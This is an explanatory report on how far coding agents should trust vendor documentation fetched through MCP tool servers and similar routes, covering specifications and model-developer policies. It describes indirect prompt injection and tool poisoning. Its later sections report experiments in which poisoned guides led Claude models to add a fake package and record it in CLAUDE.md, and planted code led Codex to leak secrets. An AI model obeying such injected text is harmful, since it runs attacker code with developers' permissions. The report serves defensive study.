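# How far AI agents should trust vendor documentation fetched through tool servers

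## How vendor documentation reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web search. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is an AI agent that writes and runs software. Most software depends on other people's products, so a coding agent regularly needs vendor documentation, which is the references, tutorials, installation instructions and recommended settings that a company or project publishes about its products. Agents often get this material through tool servers, which are programs that offer them tools or data. The agents then rely on it when they install packages, edit settings and run commands.

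An agent can trust vendor documentation in two ways. It can rely on a document to be accurate and to come from the named vendor. It can also follow the document's instructions, which presupposes that the document has authority, meaning the right to direct the agent's actions. An accurate page from the real vendor may have no authority over a particular developer's machine. How far either kind of trust is justified depends partly on provenance, the record of who wrote a text and how it reached the reader.

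### Why agents fetch documentation

A language model learns about software from text that its developer collected up to some date, the training cutoff, but products keep changing after that. The training text also tends to contain more examples of older methods than newer ones, because programmers have had more years to write about the older ones. A model may therefore use an outdated method even when the new one was in its training text.

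In *Context for Coding Agents*, Andrew Ng (2026) described a typical failure of Claude Opus 4.6, which he considered possibly the best coding model at the time. Its training cutoff was May 2025. When Ng asked it for code that calls OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it used an older interface, although OpenAI recommended a newer one that had been available for a year. It also had no information about Nano Banana, a Google image model from August 2025. This is one user's anecdote, which Ng used to launch a documentation tool. But the cause also applies to newer models, because products keep changing after their later cutoffs.

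Models also invent functions and parameters that never existed. The usual remedy for both problems is to give the model current documentation when it needs it, but the whole manual will rarely fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, a proposal for helping agents read websites, points out that context windows remain too small for most sites and that every wasted token adds delay and expense. An agent therefore reads only a few passages that somebody has to choose.

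### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. According to the project's release notes, its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads don't measure how many people or servers use the protocol, but the figure leaves little doubt that it is widely used.

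Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the developer uses, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. It manages the conversation with the model, enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. The host creates one client for each tool server, and that client passes messages between the host and the server. The server supplies the tools or data, and may run on the developer's machine or someone else's. A documentation server is a tool server that returns product or library documentation.

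The most relevant text from a tool server is its tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does, and its tool results, which come back when the model uses a tool. According to the introductory guide from the Model Context Protocol project, the host gathers the descriptions from all connected servers into a single registry for the model, and later returns each result to the model as part of the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's request. A description can therefore influence the model before it calls any tool, whereas a result arrives only after a call, and strangers may have written either.

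The July 2026 revision of MCP made the protocol stateless, so each request is self-contained and can go to any copy of the server. Older accounts of MCP describe an opening handshake between client and server. The revision removed it, so a client can now call a documentation tool straight away.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a sign-in page to a web project using an unfamiliar library. The host is connected to Context7, a documentation service from Upstash. Upstash's *Context7 Platform* lists two tools. One converts an ordinary library name into a Context7 identifier, and the other retrieves documentation for that identifier.

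Before the developer types anything, the model has received the two tool descriptions, which Upstash wrote. The project's maintainers may also have supplied an agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads as standing guidance.

When the model decides that it needs documentation for a developer's request, it writes a search query from the library's name and the task, and the client sends the query to Upstash. Upstash returns a list of candidates, which can be long. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) explains that a search for the web framework Next.js returns dozens of related repositories and sites, and that choosing the right one is critical. Upstash supplies information to guide the choice, but the model chooses, partly based on titles and descriptions that the libraries' owners can write themselves.

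A second call returns the documentation, which may come from the library's maintainers or from someone else who published a tutorial about the library. Upstash's software selects the passages, and the host adds them to the conversation. The passages contain instructions to install a package and change a setting.

The model writes an install command using the package name from the documentation. The host runs the command, though it may ask the developer first, and downloads the code from a package registry, a public store of software components. MCP does not check whether whoever wrote the documentation also controls the package. Finally, the model edits the settings file. That change remains after the conversation ends, and colleagues receive it if the developer commits the file to the shared repository.

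| Step | Who wrote the text | Who carried it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions load | Upstash | MCP client and host | The model, when it chooses a tool |
| The developer asks for a sign-in page | The developer | Host | The model |
| Search for the library | The model wrote the query; library owners and Context7 wrote the entries in the answer | Upstash, then the host | The model, when it picks a library |
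| Documentation comes back | Maintainers, other contributors, or Context7's own software | Upstash, then the host | The model, when it plans the work |
| Package installation | The model wrote the command, with a name from the documentation; the package's publisher wrote the code | Package registry | The host, with the developer's permissions |
| Settings edit | The model, following the documentation | The host's file editor | The project's software, in this session and later ones |

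The developer wrote one entry in the second column. By installation, a name that an unknown contributor typed has become a command that runs with the developer's permissions, and nobody needed to do anything unusual.

### A vendor's own documentation server

The chain is shortest when the vendor runs the server. Microsoft runs one for Microsoft Learn, its official documentation site. An agent can use it to search the documentation, fetch a complete article or search code samples, with no login and no charge. The index is updated as changes occur and refreshed completely once a day. Because Microsoft publishes the text, selects the passages and delivers them, a developer who already relies on its software does not have to trust another party to use the server.

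The chain is short, but it connects the agent to a program that somebody else can change at any time. Anthropic keeps a directory of servers that users can add to its Claude models. The directory's entries for *Microsoft Learn* and *Context7* carry the same warning that Anthropic does not control the tools and cannot verify that they will work as intended or stay the same. This wording is standard and implies nothing bad about either company, but it means that a listing in the directory does not guarantee what a server will return next month.

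### Third-party collections

Context7 gathers documentation for many vendors' products in one place. Anthropic shows 417,801 installs of the Context7 plugin. Upstash advertises Context7 as providing documentation "straight from the source", and this fairly describes what an agent gets for a well-kept library with good manuals.

The source may not be the vendor, though. According to Context7's *Adding Libraries*, anyone can add a public library without owning it. The service then extracts explanations and code examples from the documentation files in the repository. If a public repository has little or no documentation, Context7 generates examples from the source code, so the agent reads examples the vendor didn't write. Context7 refreshes popular libraries on its own schedule, and owners can also trigger an update with each change.

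Owners can also claim their library and attach rules that coding agents should follow when using it. Context7's *Library Owners* explains that these rules appear as recommendations within the documentation agents receive. Context7 now checks new rules and rejects those that would turn an agent against its user. Rules let owners address advice directly to the agent, which an ordinary manual does not. Somewhat at odds with its advertising, Upstash states in a disclaimer that the projects are community contributions and that it cannot guarantee the accuracy, completeness or security of all the documentation.

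Context Hub, which Ng launched in March 2026 with Rohit Prsad and other helpers, works from the command line and does not need MCP. Context7 also has a command-line mode. Documentation can therefore reach an agent without the protocol, and the same questions about authorship arise when it does. Ng's group wrote the initial documentation for popular services, such as databases, payment processors and language model providers, and invited vendors to contribute more. An agent that finds a gap and works out a solution can save a note for its next session. Ng also planned to let different agents share what they learn, though this feature did not exist at launch. An agent's documentation would then consist partly of other agents' conclusions, and it would be even harder to trace who wrote what.

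### The llms.txt file

A website publishes an llms.txt file to guide AI systems to its content, often its documentation. Howard proposed the convention in September 2024 and published a second version in August 2026. The file is plain text with light formatting and contains the project's name, usually a short summary, and lists of links with a note on each.

The second version specifies how an agent should use an llms.txt file. The agent reads or searches the file, finds the entry that fits its task and follows the link, which should lead to a text version of the page without menus or scripts. The first version left this open and described a separate program that expanded the whole file into one long input for the model. *Changes* (2026), the accompanying notes, drops that program from the proposal and adds standard link labels that a web page can use to point to the llms.txt file that covers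 it, so agents no longer have to guess the address. A file now covers all pages under its own path, and where several files apply, the agent should use the most specific one.

That last rule lets anyone who can publish at a path provide the llms.txt file for that path. Howard wanted to include the many authors who control only one directory on a shared host, as with project pages on GitHub. An llms.txt address on a familiar domain therefore shows that the author could write to that directory, but on a shared host it may show nothing about the domain's owner.

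The links can also lead elsewhere. Howard's example comes from FastHTML, a library for building web applications. One entry points to a reference in another project's repository, and another points to a shortened copy of the documentation for Starlette, a separate library, in a personal account on GitHub's snippet service. Both are helpful, and nobody has reason to suspect them. But an agent that starts from FastHTML's official file and follows the second link reads about Starlette in a copy that somebody else selected and stored.

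It is less certain how much agents use these files than how many exist. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of them, about two thirds produced by a plugin. Howard asserts that coding agents use the files reliably but offers no measurement. The reference site specification.website notes that llms.txt is still not a ratified standard and that no model vendor discloses whether its crawlers read it. These claims are compatible because crawlers collect pages in bulk, while coding agents look things up for a user during a task, which is the use that matters for documentation.

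### Agent instruction files

Agent instruction files are usually stored in the project, not on a vendor's site. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its maintainers, who describe it as a README for agents. These files typically contain setup commands, test commands and style rules. If a file lists tests, the agent will try to run them. When instructions conflict, the file closest to the relevant code takes precedence over more distant ones, and what the user types overrides them all.

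Estimates of how many projects include instruction files for coding agents depend on which projects are counted. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, cites earlier figures ranging from 5% of mature repositories to 21.7% of those that already use agents. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that agents tend to follow these files closely, exploring and testing more than they otherwise would. The files also raised running costs by more than 20% and generally lowered the share of tasks that the agents completed.

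Claude Code loads the file CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md in its place, at the start of every session. Anthropic describes the contents as context for the model, not enforced settings, so the model may not follow them. The file still has a privileged position in the conversation, because Claude Code delivers it as a user message directly after the application's own instructions, according to Anthropic's support pages. Text from whoever last edited the repository therefore reaches the model through the same channel as the user's own messages. This is sensible for a team's own project, but a developer who downloads a vendor's sample project and starts an agent inside it also loads any instruction file that came with the sample. Claude Code has a partial safeguard against files that other people have committed. It asks the user for approval the first time a project's file tries to import text from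 outside the working directory.

Instruction files can also lead the agent to use one of the other routes. Upstash suggests that developers add a rule to CLAUDE.md or its equivalent so that the agent always consults Context7 for library questions, setup and configuration without being asked. With that rule in place, the agent in the worked example fetches documentation without the developer deciding that it should, and a colleague may have written the rule months earlier.

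### Instructions and data in one stream

All four routes put documentation into the text that the model reads. Before the model replies, the host assembles one long sequence containing the application's standing instructions, the instruction file, the tool descriptions, the developer's request, the conversation so far and the tool results. Markers separate and label these parts, but the labels are also part of the sequence. Training gives the model, at best, a strong tendency to treat parts differently according to their labels.

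A conventional program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database will not execute the name, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate place for text that it must only read. The same process that lets it interpret a sentence in a manual also lets that sentence change what it does next.

In indirect prompt injection, someone with no right to direct an agent places instructions in content that the agent reads. When the instructions are in a tool description, the attack is usually called tool poisoning. It exploits a weakness that the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes in a post on tool annotations: language models follow instructions in content, and they cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those that an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar entry.

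Injected instructions are especially hard to detect in documentation. A command addressed to the agent stands out in an email it has to summarise, but a manual consists largely of commands to install, set or run things, and the developer wants the agent to follow many of them. An agent that ignored them all would be useless for the job. Some legitimate documentation even addresses agents directly. Pages of MCP's own specification open with a notice to fetch a complete index from an llms.txt file and consult it before exploring further. The notice is harmless and probably saves time, but it has the same form as an injected instruction, because it is a sentence in a fetched page that tells the reader to fetch something else. A filter that looks only for instructions cannot distinguish the two, so the agent has to judge whether the instruction serves the developer's task and whether its writer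 was entitled to give it.

A related term is supply-chain attack, which means harm delivered through a component or service the victim already relies on. An attacker who gets a misleading sentence into a vendor's documentation commits an indirect prompt injection, which is also a supply-chain attack if the victim relied on that vendor. A supply-chain attack can also happen without any injection, as when an attacker takes over a package that a vendor recommends in good faith in its documentation.

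### Why a read-only server can still cause harm

Documentation servers mostly look things up. They do not delete files or send messages, and a server can declare this by labeling its tools read-only. The protocol's maintainers treat that label as a hint, since a malicious server can label its tools falsely. Even an accurate label describes only what the tool does to its environment when the agent calls it, not what the agent does after reading the result.

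In the worked example, the server supplied text to a coding agent that had a shell, a file editor, network access and the developer's permissions. MCP prevents a server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers, which protects the developer's information from a curious server operator. This separation does not reduce the agent's powers. Text from the server still enters a conversation where the model can call every tool that the host has made available, including tools from other servers and those built into the host.

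The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The maintainers' post cites a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The code-running tool caused the damage, while reading the calendar was about as harmless as looking up a manual. The maintainers conclude that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. A typical coding agent can have all three capabilities once someone connects a documentation server. The project and its stored passwords are private, the documentation comes from outside, and the shell can reach the internet.

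Permission prompts may not appear at the point where the risk enters. A host may automatically approve read-only tools from a trusted server and prompt the user only for destructive ones. In practice, according to the maintainers, most clients trust a server because the user installed it and make no finer distinction. Even with a prompt before a documentation search, the user would be approving the search before the text arrives. The text's effect shows up later, as an ordinary-looking command to install a package.

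Harm can also occur without an attacker. An agent can break a working configuration by following documentation for the wrong version, or an untested example that a collection generated from source code, even if the server that supplied it is read-only.

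## What specifications and model developers say an agent should trust

The MCP project, language model developers and several security bodies have published rules on how to treat text that a tool returns. These rules are good evidence of who is responsible for a check and what behaviour a developer intends, but not of what a model will do when it reads a misleading manual, because a model may often fail to follow its own developer's rules.

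### The MCP specification

The current MCP specification, which took effect on 28 July 2026, uses capitalised key words as internet standards do. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason.

The firmest rule on trust, in Model Context Protocol's page on tools, is that clients MUST treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are structured labels, such as the one that declares a tool read-only. The rule doesn't mention the tool description, a separate free-text field where tool poisoning happens. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the previous revision, advised distrust more broadly, of "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", with the same exception for trusted servers. The protocol's list of changes since then includes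 none to these statements.

The rule only works if a client knows which servers to trust, and the page includes no test for that. When the project first discussed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation it knew it couldn't trust, according to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The project settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

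The binding requirement for tool results applies to the server, which MUST "sanitize" its outputs, but the page doesn't define the word. In web software, sanitising usually means removing characters that a browser or database would execute. That wouldn't remove the dangerous part of a poisoned manual, which is ordinary language. The requirement also relies on the party that a cautious client has most reason to doubt, since a malicious server will ignore it.

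The client's duties are recommendations. It SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and keep a log, and there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call. The page describes only format validation in detail. A server can publish a schema (a formal description of the fields in its results), and the client SHOULD check results against it, but this check does not catch a wrong package name in the right field.

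In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool result can carry standard labels for its intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified. None of these labels records who wrote the text or what authority the writer has to instruct the agent. One existing annotation comes closer by marking tools that reach entities outside their own domain. The MCP project advises treating anything external to such a tool's domain as a possible source of untrusted content, which would cover a documentation server that collects pages from many contributors. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for fuller trust labels, but MCP's interest group on annotations has not yet settled whether tool responses should carry them at all.

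The specification leaves most of the security work to the host application. The 2025 overview says hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case, and the same page says key words are binding only in capitals. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The US National Security Agency quotes this statement in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) and concludes that security in MCP systems depends on how carefully people implement them, not on guarantees from the protocol. The July revision did not reverse this. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

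A documentation server that runs on the developer's own machine needs more trust than the text it returns. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious local server can already execute any code, because the user has started it as a program. The official developer kits do not isolate the server, so anyone who wants isolation has to set it up. A developer who installs such a server has therefore trusted its publisher with the machine before the agent reads any documentation.

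### What OpenAI and Anthropic intend

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes the behaviour the company intends for its models. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the core of the document is a chain of command, which assigns each instruction an authority level so the model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users.

Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, models were to assume that tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions inside them "as information rather than instructions to follow". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes this passage and summarizes the order of precedence as platform, developer, user, then tool. The rule applied "by default", so the user could override it, for example by telling the agent to follow a particular guide.

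OpenAI's chain of command also covers requests that leave details open. Agents often use documentation to fill in those details, since a developer who asks for a sign-in page rarely specifies which package to install or which settings to change.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might write. The constitution does specify that Claude takes instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, the operators (companies that build products on Claude) and the users. Tool outputs, documents, search results and other AI agents that Claude meets in a conversation are not principals. If a retrieved vendor manual contains a command, Claude should therefore treat it as information to weigh in deciding how to serve its principals, not as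 an order.

Both companies base a text's authority on its source, so being accurate and well written doesn't give a page more authority to direct the agent. Neither approach requires the model to disbelieve documentation. The consequence OpenAI attached to the phrase "untrusted data" in 2024 concerned only the instructions in the text, though the phrase might suggest that the text is probably false.

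Under these policies, a developer can't claim that its model is behaving as intended when it obeys a command that an attacker has hidden in a manual. The policies don't show how often this happens, and the failure rate could rise from 1% to 50% without any change to them.

### Advice from security bodies

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has released its *MCP Top 10* in beta. The entry on injected context, *Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads*, still has a placeholder where the references should be. It recommends that operators keep their own instructions separate from retrieved text and record the source, retrieval time and a trust score for each result. It also recommends that they prefer verified sources, give the agent only the tools it needs, and have a person approve sensitive actions.

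One of OWASP's recommendations fits documentation badly. It advises operators to scan retrieved text for phrases that look like instructions and to block or redact them, but a strict filter would block much of a genuine manual. It also advises them to keep lists of dangerous verbs that trigger a human review, and its examples include "delete" and "export", which a database manual can hardly avoid.

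The NSA's guidance is stricter about familiar sources and recommends that nobody treat tool outputs as implicitly trusted, even from components that an organisation has already vetted. This is partly because, according to the NSA, an already connected server in many MCP systems can gain new capabilities or access to more data without a fresh request for the user's consent. The same caution applies to a reputable vendor's documentation server.

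In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, the older attack, text that somebody types into a form becomes a database command. Programmers can eliminate it by keeping that text separate from the command, but a language model has no inherent separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark some text as data or try to detect attacks, but the NCSC sees each of these methods as adding the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

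The NCSC's conclusion was more careful than some of the coverage. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC as saying it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can mitigate SQL injection. The magazine describes the usual defences as "doomed to failure", which is a stronger claim, because a defence can prevent most attacks and still leave some risk. The Record quotes the NCSC calling prompt injection a "residual risk" that organisations have to manage through careful design, construction and operation.

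The post is now a year old, and later models may well resist injection better. That would not refute the NCSC's argument, which is about how language models process text, not how often injection succeeds against any one model. The argument also explains how a developer can have a clear policy and a model that sometimes violates it.

### Origin, correctness and authority

In these documents, "untrusted" can mean that text may not come from the vendor, that it may be incorrect, or that it has no authority to direct the agent. Each of these concerns calls for a different check. For example, the agent building the sign-in page might retrieve vendor documentation that contains a command to install a package.

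If an agent fetches a page directly, the encrypted connection shows that the page came from whoever controls the vendor's web domain. If the agent fetches it through a third-party collection, the connection authenticates only the collection. MCP adds little proof of origin. Servers normally state their name and version with each result, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this information and that implementers SHOULD NOT rely on it for security decisions. Two servers may use the same name. How a server can prove its identity is still among the topics assigned to Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group. The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures to messages, which would help to show who sent a page and that nobody altered it on the way.

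Documentation written by the vendor's own staff can still be wrong. It may describe an older version, the vendor may have since renamed the package, or somebody may have mistyped the command. In the worst case, the command contains an unclaimed name, meaning a package or domain name that documentation mentions but nobody has registered. A stranger can then register the name and publish code under it, and the vendor's genuine page will direct agents to that code. Knowing that the vendor is honest doesn't rule out these errors, so the agent needs evidence from outside the page, such as the package registry's record of who publishes the package, or the library's source code. A command can also be correct in general but wrong for the current project, which may depend on an older version of the library.

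Even when a documentation page is genuine and its install command is correct, whether the agent should run the command depends on the developer's request and the team's rules. If the developer asked for a sign-in page built with this library, installing the library is part of the job. If the developer asked for a comparison of several sign-in libraries, it isn't, and the agent should report the command without running it. If the team requires approval for new packages, the agent should ask first. The page is identical in all these cases, so neither its content nor a signature or "verified" badge can authorize the agent to run the command.

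The published rules cover correctness the least of the three. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies mainly concern authority, and MCP's warning about server names concerns origin. OWASP's trust score could reflect both origin and reliability, but a score for the source does not show whether a particular package name is right. This is a serious gap for documentation, because a wrong name can do harm even if nobody gives the agent an order.

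### Documentation written as commands

A rule to treat tool output only as information makes sense if it still lets an agent follow a manual by reading each instruction as a claim from the vendor. For example, the agent reads "Install this package" as the vendor's claim that installing the package makes the library available. It then installs the package because the developer wants the library.

People routinely treat technical instructions this way. An electrician who fits a cooker follows the manufacturer's wiring sheet because the customer wants a working cooker. If the sheet also included an instruction to fit a new lock on the front door, the electrician would not do it, however official the sheet looked.

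This reading protects against commands unrelated to the task. If a page about sign-in forms contains a command to send the project's passwords somewhere, an agent that reads the command as a fact about the page has no reason to comply, since nothing in the developer's request calls for it. The protection fails against a false statement that fits the task. An agent can correctly refuse to take orders from a poisoned page but still believe a false package name on it and install the attacker's package.

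### What the user's request licenses

The developer's request can give the vendor's documentation limited authority, because someone who asks for a result normally also wants the ordinary steps towards it, and the documentation is a reasonable guide to those steps. OpenAI takes a similar position, expecting models that act as agents to fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

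A workable version of the rule has three conditions. The step must serve the task the developer set. Its effects must stay within the project and permissions the developer provided for that task. The developer would also have to regard the step as part of the job after a plain explanation of what it does. The table applies these conditions to instructions that could plausibly appear in genuine documentation.

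| Instruction in the documentation | What the developer asked for | What the request licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Install the sign-in library | A sign-in page using that library | Installing it, once the agent has checked the name |
| Install the sign-in library | A comparison of sign-in libraries | Reporting the command only |
| Read the documentation index first | Either of these | Reading it, since this changes nothing in the project |
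| Turn off a security check during testing | A sign-in page | Asking first, because the setting may survive the test |
| Also install the vendor's usage-tracking package | A sign-in page | Nothing, unless the library cannot run without it |
| Send the error log to the vendor's support service | A fix for an error | Asking first, because logs can contain private data |
| Add a standing rule to consult this vendor's documentation | A sign-in page | Nothing, because the rule would outlast the task |

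The last row resembles Upstash's suggestion that developers add a rule to CLAUDE.md so that the agent always consults Context7. A developer is entitled to accept that suggestion, but an agent that accepted it unprompted would give the vendor influence over later tasks, including those of colleagues who share the file. The usage-tracking package raises a related problem, because a vendor can write honest documentation and still favor steps that benefit itself. Researchers have tested how models handle self-interested providers.

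The rule's first condition is weak because the agent often learns which steps serve the task from the same document whose authority is in doubt. If the manual presents the tracking package as essential, installing it appears necessary. A test of relevance therefore catches crude attacks but misses those by someone who understands the product. The agent can compensate by considering what a step would do if the documentation were wrong. A mistaken colour setting takes a minute to correct, but a malicious package can copy every password on the machine before anyone notices. The greater the possible damage, the more outside evidence the agent should require before it accepts the manual's claim that a step is necessary.

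A developer can expand what an agent is permitted to do by telling it to follow a particular guide. But a developer who hasn't read the guide has approved its purpose, not every line in it, and the vendor may change the text before the agent reads it. Following links doesn't add to the agent's permission, so if the guide sends it to another project's setup page, the agent may still do only what the developer's original request allowed. Similarly, a rule in an agent instruction file to consult documentation about every library permits the agent to read the documentation but doesn't require the agent to obey it.

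The NCSC prefers to describe prompt injection by comparing the model to a "confused deputy", a program with extensive permissions that an attacker with fewer permissions induces to act for them. A coding agent that runs a manual's commands with the developer's permissions is in this position, which is why these limits matter. Under the limited-authority rule, the agent should consider on whose behalf it is acting. But the NCSC considers language models inherently confusable, so the agent can still get this wrong. Designs that enforce the limits outside the model do not rely on its judgment.

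### The cost to usefulness

People use coding agents to avoid carrying out every step themselves. An agent that asks about each command in a manual hands that work back, often to someone who used the agent because they did not know the library. According to Model Context Protocol, developers who build autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, or running the agent in a closed environment. Some users do accept restrictions, and about 17% switch on the read-only mode that GitHub offers for its tools. The NCSC discusses a proposed security measure whose own author admitted, as quoted in The Record, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Very strict rules can also defeat their purpose, because a user who sees dozens of prompts a day is likely to start approving them unread.

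OpenAI has to take this objection seriously because its *Model Spec* (2025) lists empowering developers and users among its aims, alongside preventing serious harm.

The objection is strong against a rule that requires approval for everything. MCP's 2025 overview comes close to such a rule by calling for explicit consent before any tool call, and a host that automatically approves documentation searches doesn't strictly follow it. Limited authority requires far fewer approvals. The agent can edit project files and run the tests without asking, because the developer requested that work and can undo it. It should ask only before steps that reach outside the project, outlast the task or cannot be reversed. OWASP similarly reserves human authorisation for unusual or high-impact calls.

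Package installation does not fit this division well. It is routine in programming, but it puts a stranger's code on the machine, sometimes with permission to run immediately. Approving every install is tiresome for the developer, but if the agent never asks, a single wrong package name in a genuine manual can put the developer at risk. "Install this package?" is a poor question, because the developer often knows no more about the package than the agent does. The agent would do better to check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether the library's own source code refers to it, and to involve the developer when the answers conflict.

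## Controlled experiments with poisoned documentation

Researchers test how agents treat misleading documentation by altering a document, giving an agent an ordinary task that leads to it, and inspecting the result. Mickey Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, reported the experiment closest to vendor documentation. It tested Context Hub, Andrew Ng's collection of documentation for coding agents.

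### The Context Hub test

Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects bank accounts to an app, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Both guides used a Python package that did not exist in their installation steps and code examples. Each also included an instruction for the agent to record the package in CLAUDE.md as a project standard.

Shmueli built the guides with Context Hub's own software but never added them to the public collection. Context Hub's MCP server returned them from the local disk, so the agent called the same tools and received the same kind of result as it would with genuine documentation. The agent, Claude Code, ran in an isolated container, and a script reset the project before each run. Shmueli tested three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, listed here from least to most capable. Each model did both tasks ten times at each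 of four effort levels, which set how much work the model puts into an answer, for a total of 240 runs.

A second script then searched the project for the fake package's name. The table shows how many of the 40 runs had each outcome.

| Outcome | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package added to the project, Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Package added to the project, Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Package written into CLAUDE.md, Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
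| Package written into CLAUDE.md, Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warning to the user, Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Warning to the user, Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku added the package every time and never mentioned anything odd about it. Sonnet added it in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones, so more effort seems to have helped. In some runs, Sonnet warned the user about the package but added it anyway. A developer who reads such a warning can still remove the package, but an automated pipeline may go on to install it.

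Opus never put the package into the code or the list of requirements, but in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it wrote the package's name into CLAUDE.md. A later agent would find the name in the project's own instructions, which it has less reason to suspect than an outside manual. Higher effort did not prevent these edits. They occurred in 5 of 20 runs at the lower effort levels and 10 of 20 at the higher ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

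The evidence on CLAUDE.md has two gaps. First, the script matched exact text, so a match doesn't show whether an entry requires the package or warns against it. Shmueli describes Opus's edits as documenting the package as a dependency, and has released the files from each run so that others can check. Second, Shmueli did not start a later session to see whether an agent would act on the entry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark among them that tested attacks whose effects build up across sessions.

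### How far the Context Hub result carries

The agent's standing instructions, in the system prompt, were to look up documentation in Context Hub before writing any code and to follow the setup steps there. This gave the guides more authority than a developer gives them just by connecting a documentation server. By comparison, Upstash's suggested rule for CLAUDE.md only tells an agent to consult Context7. Shmueli did not run the experiment without the instruction, so it is unknown how much it contributed to Haiku complying every time.

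The user asked the agent to follow the Stripe documentation, but only to fetch the Plaid documentation and set up the project. This difference may explain why Opus edited CLAUDE.md only in the Stripe task. Shmueli suggests that Opus may have been more wary with Plaid because Plaid is less familiar, and acknowledges that the two guides also differ in structure.

Shmueli develops LAP, a competitor to Context Hub that compiles documentation from official specifications and accepts no community contributions. The article discloses this. A commercial interest does not change the counts, but it could influence a researcher's choice of scenario and prompt. The test also begins after an altered guide has got past Context Hub's maintainers, so it does not estimate how often that would happen. It used models available in March 2026, which Shmueli identifies only by family and which Anthropic has since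 replaced.

Opus added the package in 0 of 80 runs, which is a strong result but does not establish a rate of zero. If Opus had a fixed probability *p* of adding the package in each run, the chance of 80 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^80, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out rates above roughly 4% but is compatible with one failure in every 30 runs.

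That calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they used only two guides, and 40 repetitions with one guide provide little information about how Opus would respond to a third. Taken separately, the runs with each guide only support an upper bound of about 7%. Neither figure covers a guide with a more believable package name, or one that names a real package somebody has taken over.

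### How the user's task changes the rate

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how much the user's request matters. They planted code that steals a secret in 20 real open-source projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. In 1,920 runs, the secret reached the researchers' server in these proportions:

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
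| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The planted code was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so those three can be compared directly. Their rates differ by a factor of about five. An agent that runs all the tests executes the altered file, whereas an agent that fixes a bug may never run it. Much of the difference therefore comes from how likely each task is to make the agent run the file, and the model's judgement may be no better in one task than in another.

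The phrasing of a request mattered less, although very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this in one place to agents doing less, and in another to agents exploring the project more thoroughly and coming across the altered files, so the cause is unclear. They also found that security rules in the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

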